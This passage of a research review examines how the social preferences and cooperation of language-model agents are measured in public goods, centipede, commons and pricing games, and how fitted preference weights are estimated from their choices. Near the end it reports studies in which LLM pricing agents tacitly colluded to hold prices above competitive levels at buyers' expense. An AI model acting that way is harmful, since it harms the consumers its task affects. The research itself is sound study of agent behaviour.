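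*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) asks agents directly about their beliefs. Twelve agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.4. After each round, the researchers privately ask each agent what contribution is typical and what contribution is socially acceptable. Two groups can contribute the same amount, but only these answers would show whether the agents in each group just expect others to contribute that much or also think others should.

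Asking agents about their expectations raised average contributions by 0.58 tokens for GPT-4o-mini, 0.93 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.39 for Mistral 7B. This is probably because the answers went into each agent's next prompt, so an agent that had just named an acceptable contribution saw that number when it decided how much to give. The paper acknowledges that the questions were both a measurement and an intervention. They also changed the effect of group discussion, which raised Llama's contributions when agents weren't asked about expectations but made no difference when they were.

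The answers did help predict what agents would do next. Agents raised their next contribution by 0.21 tokens for each token they had given below the amount they called acceptable, and by 0.17 for each token below the amount they called typical. Part of this is probably an artifact, because an agent that happens to give unusually little falls further short of both amounts and tends to return to its normal level anyway. When the researchers controlled for the current contribution, the figures fell to 0.13 and 0.14, and the acceptable amount was no longer the better predictor.

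Experimenters can question an agent without affecting its later play by asking in a separate call and leaving the answer out of later prompts. This is impossible with people, who remember having answered. Running some games without questions would show whether the separate calls have any effect.

### Standing in for people and acting for people

Whether an agent should match people depends on what it is for. Some researchers use agents as substitutes for human subjects, for example to predict how a group will react to a new rule. They need agents that respond as people do, not just agents that match the human average. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, letting agents punish each other lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with usable data, whereas punishment raises contributions in human experiments. Someone who tested a punishment rule on those four models could wrongly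 advise against it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that matching the human average may be enough to forecast that average under similar conditions, but not to predict how individuals respond to new incentives.

An agent that manages a shared budget for its user has no such reason to imitate people. The decline that models fail to reproduce is bad for the group. At Gemma's final contribution rate of 99%, each player earns 31.9 points in the last round, compared with 21.8 at the human rate of 15%. The user needs to know how the agent responds to partners who behave differently from itself. If Gemma gave just as much to three partners who contributed nothing, its user would lose about 12 points a round. Games between copies can't show whether it would do this.

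Human behavior still matters if some of the partners are people, because the agent has to anticipate what they will do. Most of the conditional cooperators among the students gave a little less than the other players. GPT-4o's replies in the prisoner's dilemma suggest that it might respond to even the smallest shortfall by never cooperating again. An agent that did this would soon stop cooperating with most of those students.

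## Estimating how much weight an agent gives to others

Varying an agent's payoffs and partners produces a long table of choices. Researchers who want to compare agents often reduce such a table to the weight an agent gives to others, like the 0.10 that Goeree and colleagues estimated for a typical student. Estimating this weight requires assumptions about what else the agent cares about, what it expects others to do and how often it makes mistakes.

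### From allocations to an angle

The simplest method is to have the agent divide points between itself and someone who has no say, so that its expectations about the other person play no part. Psychologists often use the Slider Measure for this, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, developed to measure people's concern for others. It has six questions, each offering a range of allocations. In one question, the options run from 100 points for the respondent and 50 for the other person to 50 and 100. In another, the respondent always gets 85 and decides whether the other person gets 15, 85 or something in between. The answers give an angle:

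angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

Respondents with an angle above 57.15° count as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and those below −12.04° as competitive.

Suppose an agent values a point for the other person 0.6 times as much as a point for itself. When it must give up one point for each point the other person gains, it keeps 100 and leaves the other person 50. It gives up 35 points if the other person gains 85, and 15 if they gain 35, but it won't give up 35 if they gain only 15. Over the six questions, it averages 84.2 points for itself and 75.8 for the other person, so its angle is arctan(25.8/34.2), or 37.1°, which is prosocial.

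We can repeat the calculation for other weights, assuming nine options per question:

| Preference weight | Mean to self | Mean to other | Angle | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.36 | 92.5 | 55.8 | 7.8° | Individualistic |
| 0.51 to 0.92 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 37.1° | Prosocial |
| 1.09 to 1.99 | 75.8 | 84.2 | 52.9° | Prosocial |
| Above 2.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 61.4° | Altruistic |

Weights between these ranges produce angles in between. An agent with a weight of 0.05 gets the same score as one with a weight of 0.35, so the angle is a coarser scale than it looks. The typical student with a weight of 0.10 would count as an individualist. The angle also can't distinguish a wish for a high total from a wish for equality, because a respondent who always minimizes the gap between the two payoffs scores 37.5°. Murphy and colleagues wrote nine optional questions to tell these two motives apart.

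People's scores are stable, since the two angles had a correlation of 0.915 among 46 subjects who took the test twice, a week apart. But when 100 other people took the test and then played a single prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was only 0.239. So even in people, a reliable questionnaire score only weakly predicts behavior in a game.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave the test to language models in an early study, *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They told each model to adopt one of the four orientations, had it write a goal for itself, and measured how closely its answers matched the assigned orientation. The models tended towards neutral values rather than pronounced ones.

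### Different weights when ahead and behind

The angle averages over questions where the respondent ends up with more than the other person and questions where the respondent ends up with less. Many people are more generous in the first situation. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, allowed for this with separate weights. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, give the version for two players, which we can write as

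utility = (1 − k) × own payoff + k × other's payoff

where k equals ρ when the agent is ahead and σ when it is behind. The preference weight is k/(1 − k).

An agent with ρ and σ both at zero is selfish. If both are positive, it wants both payoffs to rise. If both are negative, it is competitive. If σ is negative and ρ is above one half, it will give up some of its own payoff to narrow the gap, whether it is ahead or behind. According to Capraro and colleagues, selfishness explained 68% of the choices in Charness and Rabin's experiments, dislike of inequality explained 75%, and positive weights explained 97%, but positive weights cover a wide range of values, so they can fit more choices than selfishness can.

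An agent with separate weights for being ahead and behind can cooperate conditionally without any wish to reciprocate. If ρ is 0.4 and σ is 0.1, its preference weight is 0.67 when it is ahead and 0.11 when it is behind. In a two-player public goods game with a return of 0.7, contributing a token costs the agent 0.3 and gives its partner 0.7, so it contributes if its weight is above 0.43. If both start with the same endowment, whoever has contributed less is ahead. The agent therefore contributes until it has matched its partner, and then stops. A single weight fitted to its choices would depend on how generous its partners were.

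A 2023 draft by the economist John Horton tested versions of GPT-3 on these games. The current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), uses newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model chose one allocation from each of several pairs, such as 600 for itself and 400 for the other player, or 300 and 700. Without further instructions, Llama-3-70B was fairly selfish and the other three models mostly maximized the total. When told to care only about fairness, the total or their own payoff, the models almost always did so.

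Horton and colleagues then looked for the mix of these three types that best reproduced people's choices. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 53% selfish, 37% total-maximizing and 10% fair. In a different set of games with two stages, the mixes reduced the mean squared error from 0.182 to 0.094. That corresponds to a typical error of about 31 percentage points instead of 43, which is still large. Because the prompt assigned each simulated agent its type, the percentages describe the people whom the simulation imitates, not GPT-4o's own values.

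### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

These methods mostly assume that a choice directly expresses what the agent wants. But in a game with several rounds, an agent may also plan badly, repeat itself or choose carelessly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) presents the Preference-Behavior Model, which estimates preferences and these imperfections at the same time.

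The preference part has four numbers:

utility = M × [(1 − A) × own payoff + A × partner's payoff] − Q × |own payoff − partner's payoff| + V × environmental outcome

M is the weight on money, A is the partner's share of that weight, Q is the weight on inequality, and V is the weight on the environment. M, V and the absolute value of Q add up to 1. A negative Q means the agent likes inequality. The prompt lists the environmental outcome as a separate score alongside the tokens. In this formula, the agent that matches its partner's contributions has A = 0.25, M = 0.87, Q = 0.13 and V = 0.

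Five more numbers describe how the agent turns these values into moves:

- *Discounting* (δ) is how much it values later rounds compared with the current one.
- *Short planning* (ω) is the probability that it considers only the current round.
- *Precision* (β) is how reliably it picks the options it values more. At a precision of 20, a selfish agent is about 7.4 times as likely to choose an action that earns it one extra token.
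- *Repetition* (b) is a tendency to repeat its last action or, if negative, to avoid it.
- *Lapses* (ε) are choices made completely at random.

With eleven possible actions, the probability of choosing any one of them is

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × F + ω × S] + ε/11

F is the action's probability when the agent plans over all remaining rounds, and S is its probability when the agent considers only the current round. Both already account for precision and repetition.

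Fitting the model involves trying many combinations of the nine numbers. Each combination assigns a probability to every move the agent made, and the combinations that make those moves more likely count for more. The method starts with a mild assumption that agents plan well and rarely make mistakes, which the data can overturn. The result is a range of plausible values for each number. If either selfishness or planning only a short way ahead could explain low contributions, the ranges for both stay wide.

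### Three games and fifteen questionnaires

Abels and colleagues tested three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played with a scripted partner for one to five rounds, receiving ten tokens a round. The prompt stated the partner's rule, so the agent didn't have to guess what the partner would do.

In the public goods game, the contributor's return and the partner's return varied separately, as they did for Goeree's students. Contributions helped the environment in some scenarios and harmed it in others, so helping the partner could mean harming the environment. In the collective-risk game, players could lose some or all of the tokens they kept in a round if their contributions fell short of a threshold. In the commons game, they harvested a shared stock, and each unit of effort earned less as the total harvest rose. The researchers drew 500 scenarios for each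 game and ran 100 of them ten times and the rest once, for a total of 1,400 plays of each game per model under each set of instructions.

The researchers used 24 sets of instructions, called profiles, and a control condition with no profile. The profiles describe in words whether to care about one's own payoff, the other's, equality or inequality, the environment, or some combination. In one profile, the aim is to choose the option that "leaves other people materially best off". The researchers assigned target weights to every profile except the one that describes indifference to everything. A profile based on caring about one's own payoff and the environment, for example, has a target of one half for each.

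The same models also answered 15 sets of questions about dividing tokens or giving them up for an environmental cause. Ten were established tests, including the Slider Measure, and five were new. The researchers fitted the same utility formula to the answers but allowed for only two imperfections, limited precision and lapses, because the questions require no planning.

In the control condition, all three models valued the other party's payoff about as much as their own in the questionnaires (a preference weight of about 1), but their weight on their partner's payoff was close to 0 in all three games. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the questionnaires. Their concern about inequality was close to zero in both.

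Abels and colleagues then used the questionnaire answers to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than its answers predicted, so bad planning over several rounds can't explain the gap. The difference in recipients might. In the questionnaires, tokens go to a passive recipient, while the partner in the games follows a stated rule. A model has less reason to be generous if it infers that its partner is a program. Running the questionnaires with a recipient described as a rule-following program would test this.

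### What carries over from one game to another

The profiles had large effects on the fitted weights:

| Instructed value | Average estimate, games | Average estimate, questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (A) of 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share (A) of 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money (M) of 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (M) of 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (M) of 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Inequality (Q) of −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
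| Environment (V) of 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment (V) of 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the commons game and 0.83 in the questionnaires. These correlations are high in large part because the models followed the extreme profiles closely. Intermediate profiles were harder to tell apart, and in the games the targets of 1/3 and 1/2 for money led to almost the same estimate. The average of 0.76 for the environment combines very different results across games. The purely environmental profile scored 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the commons game.

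A model whose estimated weight misses an intermediate target may still have followed its instructions. For such a profile, the researchers prompt the model to balance two goals but don't specify how many tokens a unit of environmental benefit is worth. The target of one half is their interpretation of that prompt.

The researchers tested whether the estimates describe real regularities by fitting the model to three-quarters of the scenarios in each game and predicting the moves in the rest. They compared it with a version that kept the preferences at their targets and fitted only the five imperfections. The full model predicted better in every game on all six measures, including how often the most likely action was the one taken and how well the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies, so the departures from the targets were systematic. A version that fitted the preferences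 but assumed perfect planning and almost no errors also predicted worse than the full model on most measures.

A harder test is to fit the model in one game and use it unchanged to predict play in another. Abels and colleagues compared these predictions with those for an agent that has the instructed preferences and almost never errs. The transferred model usually predicted the actual move at least as often. It did slightly worse in a few cases, such as predicting Muse's public goods play from its commons play. Fits from the collective-risk game transferred best. For all three language models, they predicted each of the other two games better than fits from the third game did. The transferred model predicted the results of the moves less reliably. Fits from the commons game always predicted payoffs and environmental outcomes in the public goods game worse than the instructed preferences did.

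Estimates from one game matched estimates from another game better than they matched questionnaire estimates, especially for the weights on money and the environment. The altruism share was an exception for Gemma and Qwen, whose questionnaire and game estimates of it agreed well once the models had a profile. The main result is that questionnaires don't consistently predict play, while fits from other games retain predictive value. This result is therefore strongest for the money and environmental weights.

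The transfer scores also average over the 23 profiles with targets and leave out the control condition. A model that follows the instruction to help others in one game will probably follow it in the next, so the instructions may account for much of what carries over. The benchmark is also easy to beat on some measures, because it is an agent that almost never errs and so gives hardly any probability to the moves it fails to predict. A benchmark with the instructed preferences and an ordinary error rate would have been harder to beat.

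### Giving a model someone else's weights

Abels and Lenaerts also worked on a study that reverses the process, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, October 2026). The team gave models real people's Slider Measure answers and tested whether the models then played like those people.

The test was the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. Whoever stops gets three-quarters of a pot and the other player gets the rest. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, for up to six turns. If nobody stops, both get nothing in one version and an equal split in the other. If both players are selfish and expect each other to be selfish, the first player would stop at the first turn, although both could earn more later.

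Saponara and colleagues had data from 164 people for the first version and 162 for the second. They asked eight models, with reasoning turned off, for a choice at every turn. They then repeated the questions with each of 56 answer patterns from the human sample added to the prompt, along with the resulting angle and its label. They averaged these results, weighting each pattern by how common it was.

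| | No final payoff | Equal final split |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without a profile | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |

The error is the average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of stopping. More prosocial profiles generally made models pass more often. The one exception was the last turn of the first version, where they made models stop slightly more often. This makes sense because stopping there saves both players from getting nothing.

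The remaining errors are large. In the version with no final payoff, tossing a coin at every turn would match people more closely than six of the eight models do, even with the profiles. In the other version, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best despite passing less than 23% of a comprehension test about the game, so a model can evidently match people's average choices without understanding the rules.

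When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the Slider Measure without a profile, the models' angles didn't predict how they played. The angles also depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose for itself and as prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Reversing the order of the options, which leaves the payoffs unchanged, tended to lower the angle. The models could act on a weight given in their prompt, but they didn't seem to have a stable weight of their own.

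### Different causes for the same choices

The centipede game shows why it can be impossible to infer the weight a player gives to the other's payoff from play alone. At the first turn, a player can stop and take 30, leaving 10 for the other. If the first player passes and the other stops, the first gets 20 and the other gets 60. A player who is sure the other will stop therefore gives up 10 points by passing and raises the other's payoff by 50, so passing requires a weight above 0.2. But a completely selfish player will also pass if it thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that the other will pass too, because it could then stop at the third turn and take 90. A pass could therefore be due to generosity, optimism about the partner or both.

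The experimenter has to control or measure the agent's expectations, because more data of the same kind wouldn't help. This can be done by telling the agent what rule its partner will follow, as Abels and colleagues did, or by asking the agent in a separate call what it expects. If the agent misreads the stated rule or doesn't believe it, the error will still bias the estimated weight.

Planning errors can hide even a very large weight on others. In the commons game of Willis and colleagues, early restraint lowers an agent's score by about 1.3 points and gives the others about 2.1, so an agent that understands this shows restraint if its weight is above roughly 0.62. An agent that considers only the current round thinks restraint would lose it 2 points and benefit nobody, so it takes the larger harvest however much it cares about the others, and someone who assumed perfect planning would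 call it selfish. One-round games can help separate selfishness from poor planning, because planning ahead makes no difference in them. If an agent is generous in one-round games but takes too much in longer ones, poor planning is the more likely cause.

A selfish agent and one that cares about others can also choose the same action, as in the harmony game described earlier. In the commons game of Abels and colleagues, harvesting too much lowers the agent's own returns, so even selfish agents have a reason to hold back. The models' partners often did well in that game, even though the models gave almost no weight to the partners' payoffs.

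Doubling all of an agent's weights and halving its precision leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, so we can estimate only the ratios between the weights from its choices. Abels and colleagues therefore make the weights add up to 1. They also acknowledge that fitting preferences and imperfections together may not separate them uniquely. If an agent cares about something the formula leaves out, such as keeping a promise, the fit will attribute that motive to whichever parameter comes closest.

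### The model or the prompt?

A fitted weight describes a model together with a prompt and a type of task, so it would be misleading to report it as a property of Gemma or Qwen alone. In the games, changing the profile moved the partner's share from 0.05 to 0.93, nearly the whole possible range. Without a profile, the share fell from about one half in questionnaires to almost zero in games.

Human preferences depend on the situation too. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with $10 could give up to $5 to someone who had $5. About 70% gave something. When people could also take $1 from the other person, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. If people put a fixed weight on each payoff, adding an option that most of them reject would not make them less generous. Capraro and colleagues also cite a large study in which eight standard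 measures of prosocial behavior fell into three nearly unrelated groups: altruism, punishment and dislike of inequality. A single number may therefore not be enough to describe how prosocial people are, either.

The ranking of models by how faithfully they carry out their instructions depends on the task, so this faithfulness doesn't seem to be a property of the model alone. In the games, the correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse, but in the questionnaires Gemma had the lowest correlation of the three.

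A company that always runs an agent with the same system prompt can still use a weight fitted with that exact prompt, in games whose payoffs resemble the agent's work. A broader claim would require testing other wordings. Abels and colleagues used one wording for each profile and one description for each game, so we can't tell from their results how much of a weight comes from the phrasing. A researcher could measure this by writing each profile in five ways and fitting each version separately. If the weights differed as much between wordings as between models, there would be little point in ranking the models by them.

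## Measuring what the group ends up with

A preference weight describes what one agent seems to value. The group's outcome also depends on the other agents, the rules and the timing of each choice, so researchers need to measure it separately. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) defined four outcome measures for agents that learn a game by trial and error.

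### Four measures and a benchmark

In their game, agents collect apples on a map. Apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby, and a patch that agents pick clean never recovers during that game. Agents can also fire a beam that takes another agent out of play for 25 steps. Like Piatti and colleagues after them, Perolat and colleagues thought that one number wasn't enough, so they calculated four:

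- *Efficiency* is the total reward of all agents divided by the number of time steps.
- *Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- *Sustainability* is the average time at which agents collect rewards. It falls if the apples run out early.
- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out after a hit from the beam.

If there are N agents and agent i ends with Rᵢ, then

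equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × sum of all Rᵢ)

This equals 1 if everyone ends with the same amount and 1/N if one agent has everything.

A total per time step means little without a benchmark, and studies of language models use different benchmarks. Willis and colleagues rescale the total so that 0 is the worst a group could do and 1 is the best. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) divide each round's harvest by the largest harvest that the stock could sustain, so their efficiency measure can exceed 100%. They also report survival time, the number of rounds before the stock falls to a minimum level or the first agent starves, rather than a survival rate like GovSim's.

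### The same restraint with different harvests

Suppose three groups of four agents play ten rounds of the commons game of Willis and colleagues, in which restraint means taking an eighth of the stock instead of a quarter. Each group starts with a full stock of 16 and shows restraint in 36 of its 40 choices, so all three have a restraint rate of 90%:

- In the *early* group, all four agents take the larger share in round 1 and show restraint from then on.
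- In the *late* group, all four show restraint until round 10 and then take the larger share.
- In the *uneven* group, one agent takes the larger share in the first four rounds, and nobody else ever does.

| | Early | Late | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Total harvest | 16 | 88 | 73.4 |
| Share of the best total | 18% | 100% | 83% |
| Rescaled from worst (0%) to best (100%) | 0% | 100% | 80% |
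| Share of the largest sustainable harvest | 20% | 110% | 92% |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Sustainability (average round with a harvest) | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Stock left after the last harvest | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |

The early group takes all 16 units in the first round. Its 36 restrained choices all come afterwards, when each agent chooses to take an eighth of what is left but nothing is left. No agent gives anything up by making these choices, and they help nobody. A program that counts choices would still record them as cooperation.

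None of the other measures would be enough alone. Equality is perfect in the early group because its members are equally poor. Sustainability is the same in the late and uneven groups, although the late group leaves an empty lake. That matters a great deal if someone else needs the lake in the eleventh round, but not if the game really ends after ten. In the uneven group, the heavy user ends with 23.3 units and the others with 16.7 each. Everyone would have had 20 if all four had always shown restraint, so the heavy user gained 3.3 and the others together lost almost 10.

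### Larger groups and copied strategies

Willis and colleagues measured outcomes in groups of 4 to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, using four synonyms for each, such as "altruistic" for collective and "opportunistic" for selfish. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games. Because the strategies are code, hundreds of them can play together without further calls to the models. In each round, a strategy receives only the number of other players that cooperated in the previous round.

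They first ran every strategy against all possible histories of three opponents over seven rounds. In the public goods game, the collective strategies by Claude and GPT cooperated 68% and 67% of the time, and Gemini's only 39%. But when the strategies played each other, Gemini's groups were the most robust. They earned well even when every member had a selfish strategy, whereas all-selfish GPT groups earned close to the minimum. Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely to cooperate in the first round, which gave the other players some cooperation to respond to. An average over all possible histories gives little weight to the first round.

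A second game shows how little a cooperation rate can reveal about payoffs. Everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and each player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit. In a group of 64, the totals per round are:

| Contributors | Cooperation rate | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64 |
| 31 | 48% | 33 |
| 32 | 50% | 160 |
| 64 | 100% | 128 |

The best outcome has exactly 32 contributors, and the worst has 31. Each contribution beyond 32 is wasted, and members with collective strategies often contributed too much. Groups of all three models therefore did best when only about half of their members had collective strategies.

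Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copy each other. In each generation, every user's agent plays four games. Users then copy each other much as the agents did in the simulation by Huynh and colleagues, but they can take over an attitude as well as a model. With equal payoffs the chance of switching is one half, and a higher payoff makes it only somewhat more likely. The next table shows the averages at the end of 2,000 generations:

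| | Public goods | Threshold game | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4: efficiency (rescaled) | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Groups of 4: users with a collective attitude | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 64: efficiency (rescaled) | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Groups of 64: users with a collective attitude | 11% | 9% | 19% |

On the rescaled measure, a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24% in the threshold game and 0% in the public goods game. The 23% in the threshold game is therefore no better than the 4% in the public goods game.

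Within any public goods group, an agent that keeps its unit earns one more than an agent that contributes, so copying higher earners favors keeping. Small groups can offset this because some groups of four consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and these do so well that other users copy them. In groups of 64 this almost never happens, and every group ends up with a similar mix of agents. Huynh and colleagues found the opposite effect when the population grew but the groups stayed at six, so a large population isn't in itself the problem.

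In the public goods game, however, the return on contributing also fell as groups grew. The multiplier stayed at 2, so the marginal per capita return dropped from 0.5 in groups of 4 to 0.03 in groups of 64. A player who contributed one unit therefore lost 0.5 units in the smaller groups and 0.97 in the larger ones, while the group as a whole gained a net 1 unit in both. A version with a constant return, like the experiments by Isaac and Walker, would show how much of the decline comes from group size alone.

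The results also depend on how strongly payoffs influence copying, although large groups did badly at every strength tested. Willis and colleagues say the results describe where such copying leads and are not a forecast.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Copying whatever earns the most doesn't always drive out cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared ways of changing a game so that even selfish players have a reason to cooperate. Six models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other dilemmas. The prompt told each to maximize its own points. The researchers tested four mechanisms:

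- *Repetition.* The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round but see their new partner's recent history. In an extended version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- *Mediation.* Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
- *Contracts.* Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

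In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate but defects for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates now gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating is the same as defecting, which is already the player's best move, so delegating never lowers a player's payoff. A contract under which each defector gives the other player 1.5 points also makes cooperating the better choice. A player then gets 2 instead of 1.5 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector.

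The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| | Average payoff, equal mix of models | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, extended history | 0.23 | not calculated |
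| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, five models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time. It averaged −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, while the other five averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. Selection therefore eliminated GPT-4o, and the average payoff fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models earned less by defecting, and selection favored those that cooperated.

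GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as always better for it but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable", so it would be a mistake to see it as a generous agent that the others drove out.

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, but the results for reputation were poor. A reputation system can't sustain cooperation if a good record makes others less cooperative, and models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

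The average for contracts also hides large differences between models. In the equal mix, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. (Scores can exceed 1 because of payments between players.) The group recovered most of the available gains, but some members received far more of them than others, so a total needs to be reported with a measure of equality.

### One model in several games

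Even for a single model, different games can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it has become more cooperative. The company General Reasoning trained *Avalon-M1* to work in teams whose members all receive credit for the team's result. The researchers tested saved versions of the model on games that weren't part of its training, and each game gave a different picture:

- *Public goods.* The average contribution was 49% of the endowment at training step 50, peaked at 81% at step 100 and fell to 31% at step 150. By steps 186 to 200, it had recovered to between 50% and 53%.
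- *Public goods with punishment.* Contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.
- *Fishery.* Agents always asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed.
- *Stag hunt.* Agents can take a small guaranteed payoff or try for a larger one that requires six of the eight to take part. The share trying for the larger one fell from 98% to 56%.
- *Two teams.* The share of tokens that agents spent on harming the other team fell from 56% to 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12%.

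Someone who tested only steps 50 and 200 would conclude that training had no effect on public goods contributions. Averaging across games can also hide changes. Suppose a "cooperativeness score" averaged the share choosing the stag and the share of tokens not spent on harm. It would start at 71% and end at about 72%, even though agents had become much less willing to rely on each other and much less hostile to the other team.

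The fishery result is also easy to explain, because the prompt stated the sustainable quota and an agent only had to request that number. The public goods game had no such number, and contributions depended on trust. In 71% of the runs from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. The steady restraint in the fishery shows that the model follows a stated limit, but it might not be as restrained if it had to work out the limit itself.

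In the game with two teams, agents could also give tokens to a pool that benefited all eight players, but it never received more than 1% of the tokens. Agents either kept the tokens they had been spending on harm or gave them to their own team, so a measure that counted only gifts to teammates would have recorded an increase in cooperation.

### Who counts as the group

Every measure so far adds up the players' payoffs, but players sometimes cooperate at someone else's expense. The clearest example is price collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by not undercutting each other.

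Suppose two sellers each pay 1 to make a unit, and each sells

10 − 2 × own price + other seller's price

This is a version of the demand formula that Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The competitive price is 4, at which each seller earns 18. If both charge 5.5, the price that maximizes their joint profit, each earns 20.25. If one drops to 4 while the other stays at 5.5, the first earns 22.5 and the other 13.5. When the sellers can choose only between these two prices, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the "cooperative" choice is to keep the price high. A seller that does so when the other also does has these effects:

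| | Change |
|---|---|
| Private effect | −2.25 |
| Effect on the other seller | +6.75 |
| Group effect, counting the sellers only | +4.5 |
| Effect on buyers | −9 |
| Effect on everyone | −4.5 |

The effect on buyers is the change in their surplus, which is the most they would pay minus what they do pay. Under the nine-way classification described earlier, this choice is an altruistic sacrifice if the group includes only the two sellers, but lose-lose if it also includes the buyers.

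In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told two language-model pricing agents to maximize long-term profit, without suggesting collusion or letting them communicate. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When a competitor cut its price, they responded with low prices for several rounds and then gradually raised them again. This is conditional cooperation, which would look prosocial in a public goods game.

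Small changes in the prompt made a large difference. One version repeated the instruction to focus on long-term profit, and another included a note that lower prices could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought total profits close to monopoly levels. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), prices under that version sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, which hurts sellers as well as buyers.

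Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning influenced prices. They reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's reasoning with text, taken from another run, that advised avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A later test with GPT-5.2 also produced prices above the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to measure how far prices rose when the sellers differed. They prompted "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximize it over a short one.

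| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Part of the jump from two sellers to three may come from the benchmark, since the competitive price is normally lower when there are more sellers. Collusion can still happen with five sellers. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and the leading firms cut output to keep prices high. If we measure how much each agent holds back, cutting output to raise prices looks the same as leaving fish in a lake.

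In the results of Keppo and colleagues, mixing patient and short-sighted agents would look like a failure of cooperation to someone who considered only the sellers, but it is good for buyers. The mechanisms in *CoopEval* could be misjudged in a similar way, because a contract that stops two agents from undercutting each other is also a cartel agreement. Tewolde and colleagues themselves warn that cooperation can harm people whom the agents disregard. A study should therefore state whose payoffs its total includes and report the effects on everyone else separately.

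### Good outcomes without good intentions, and the reverse

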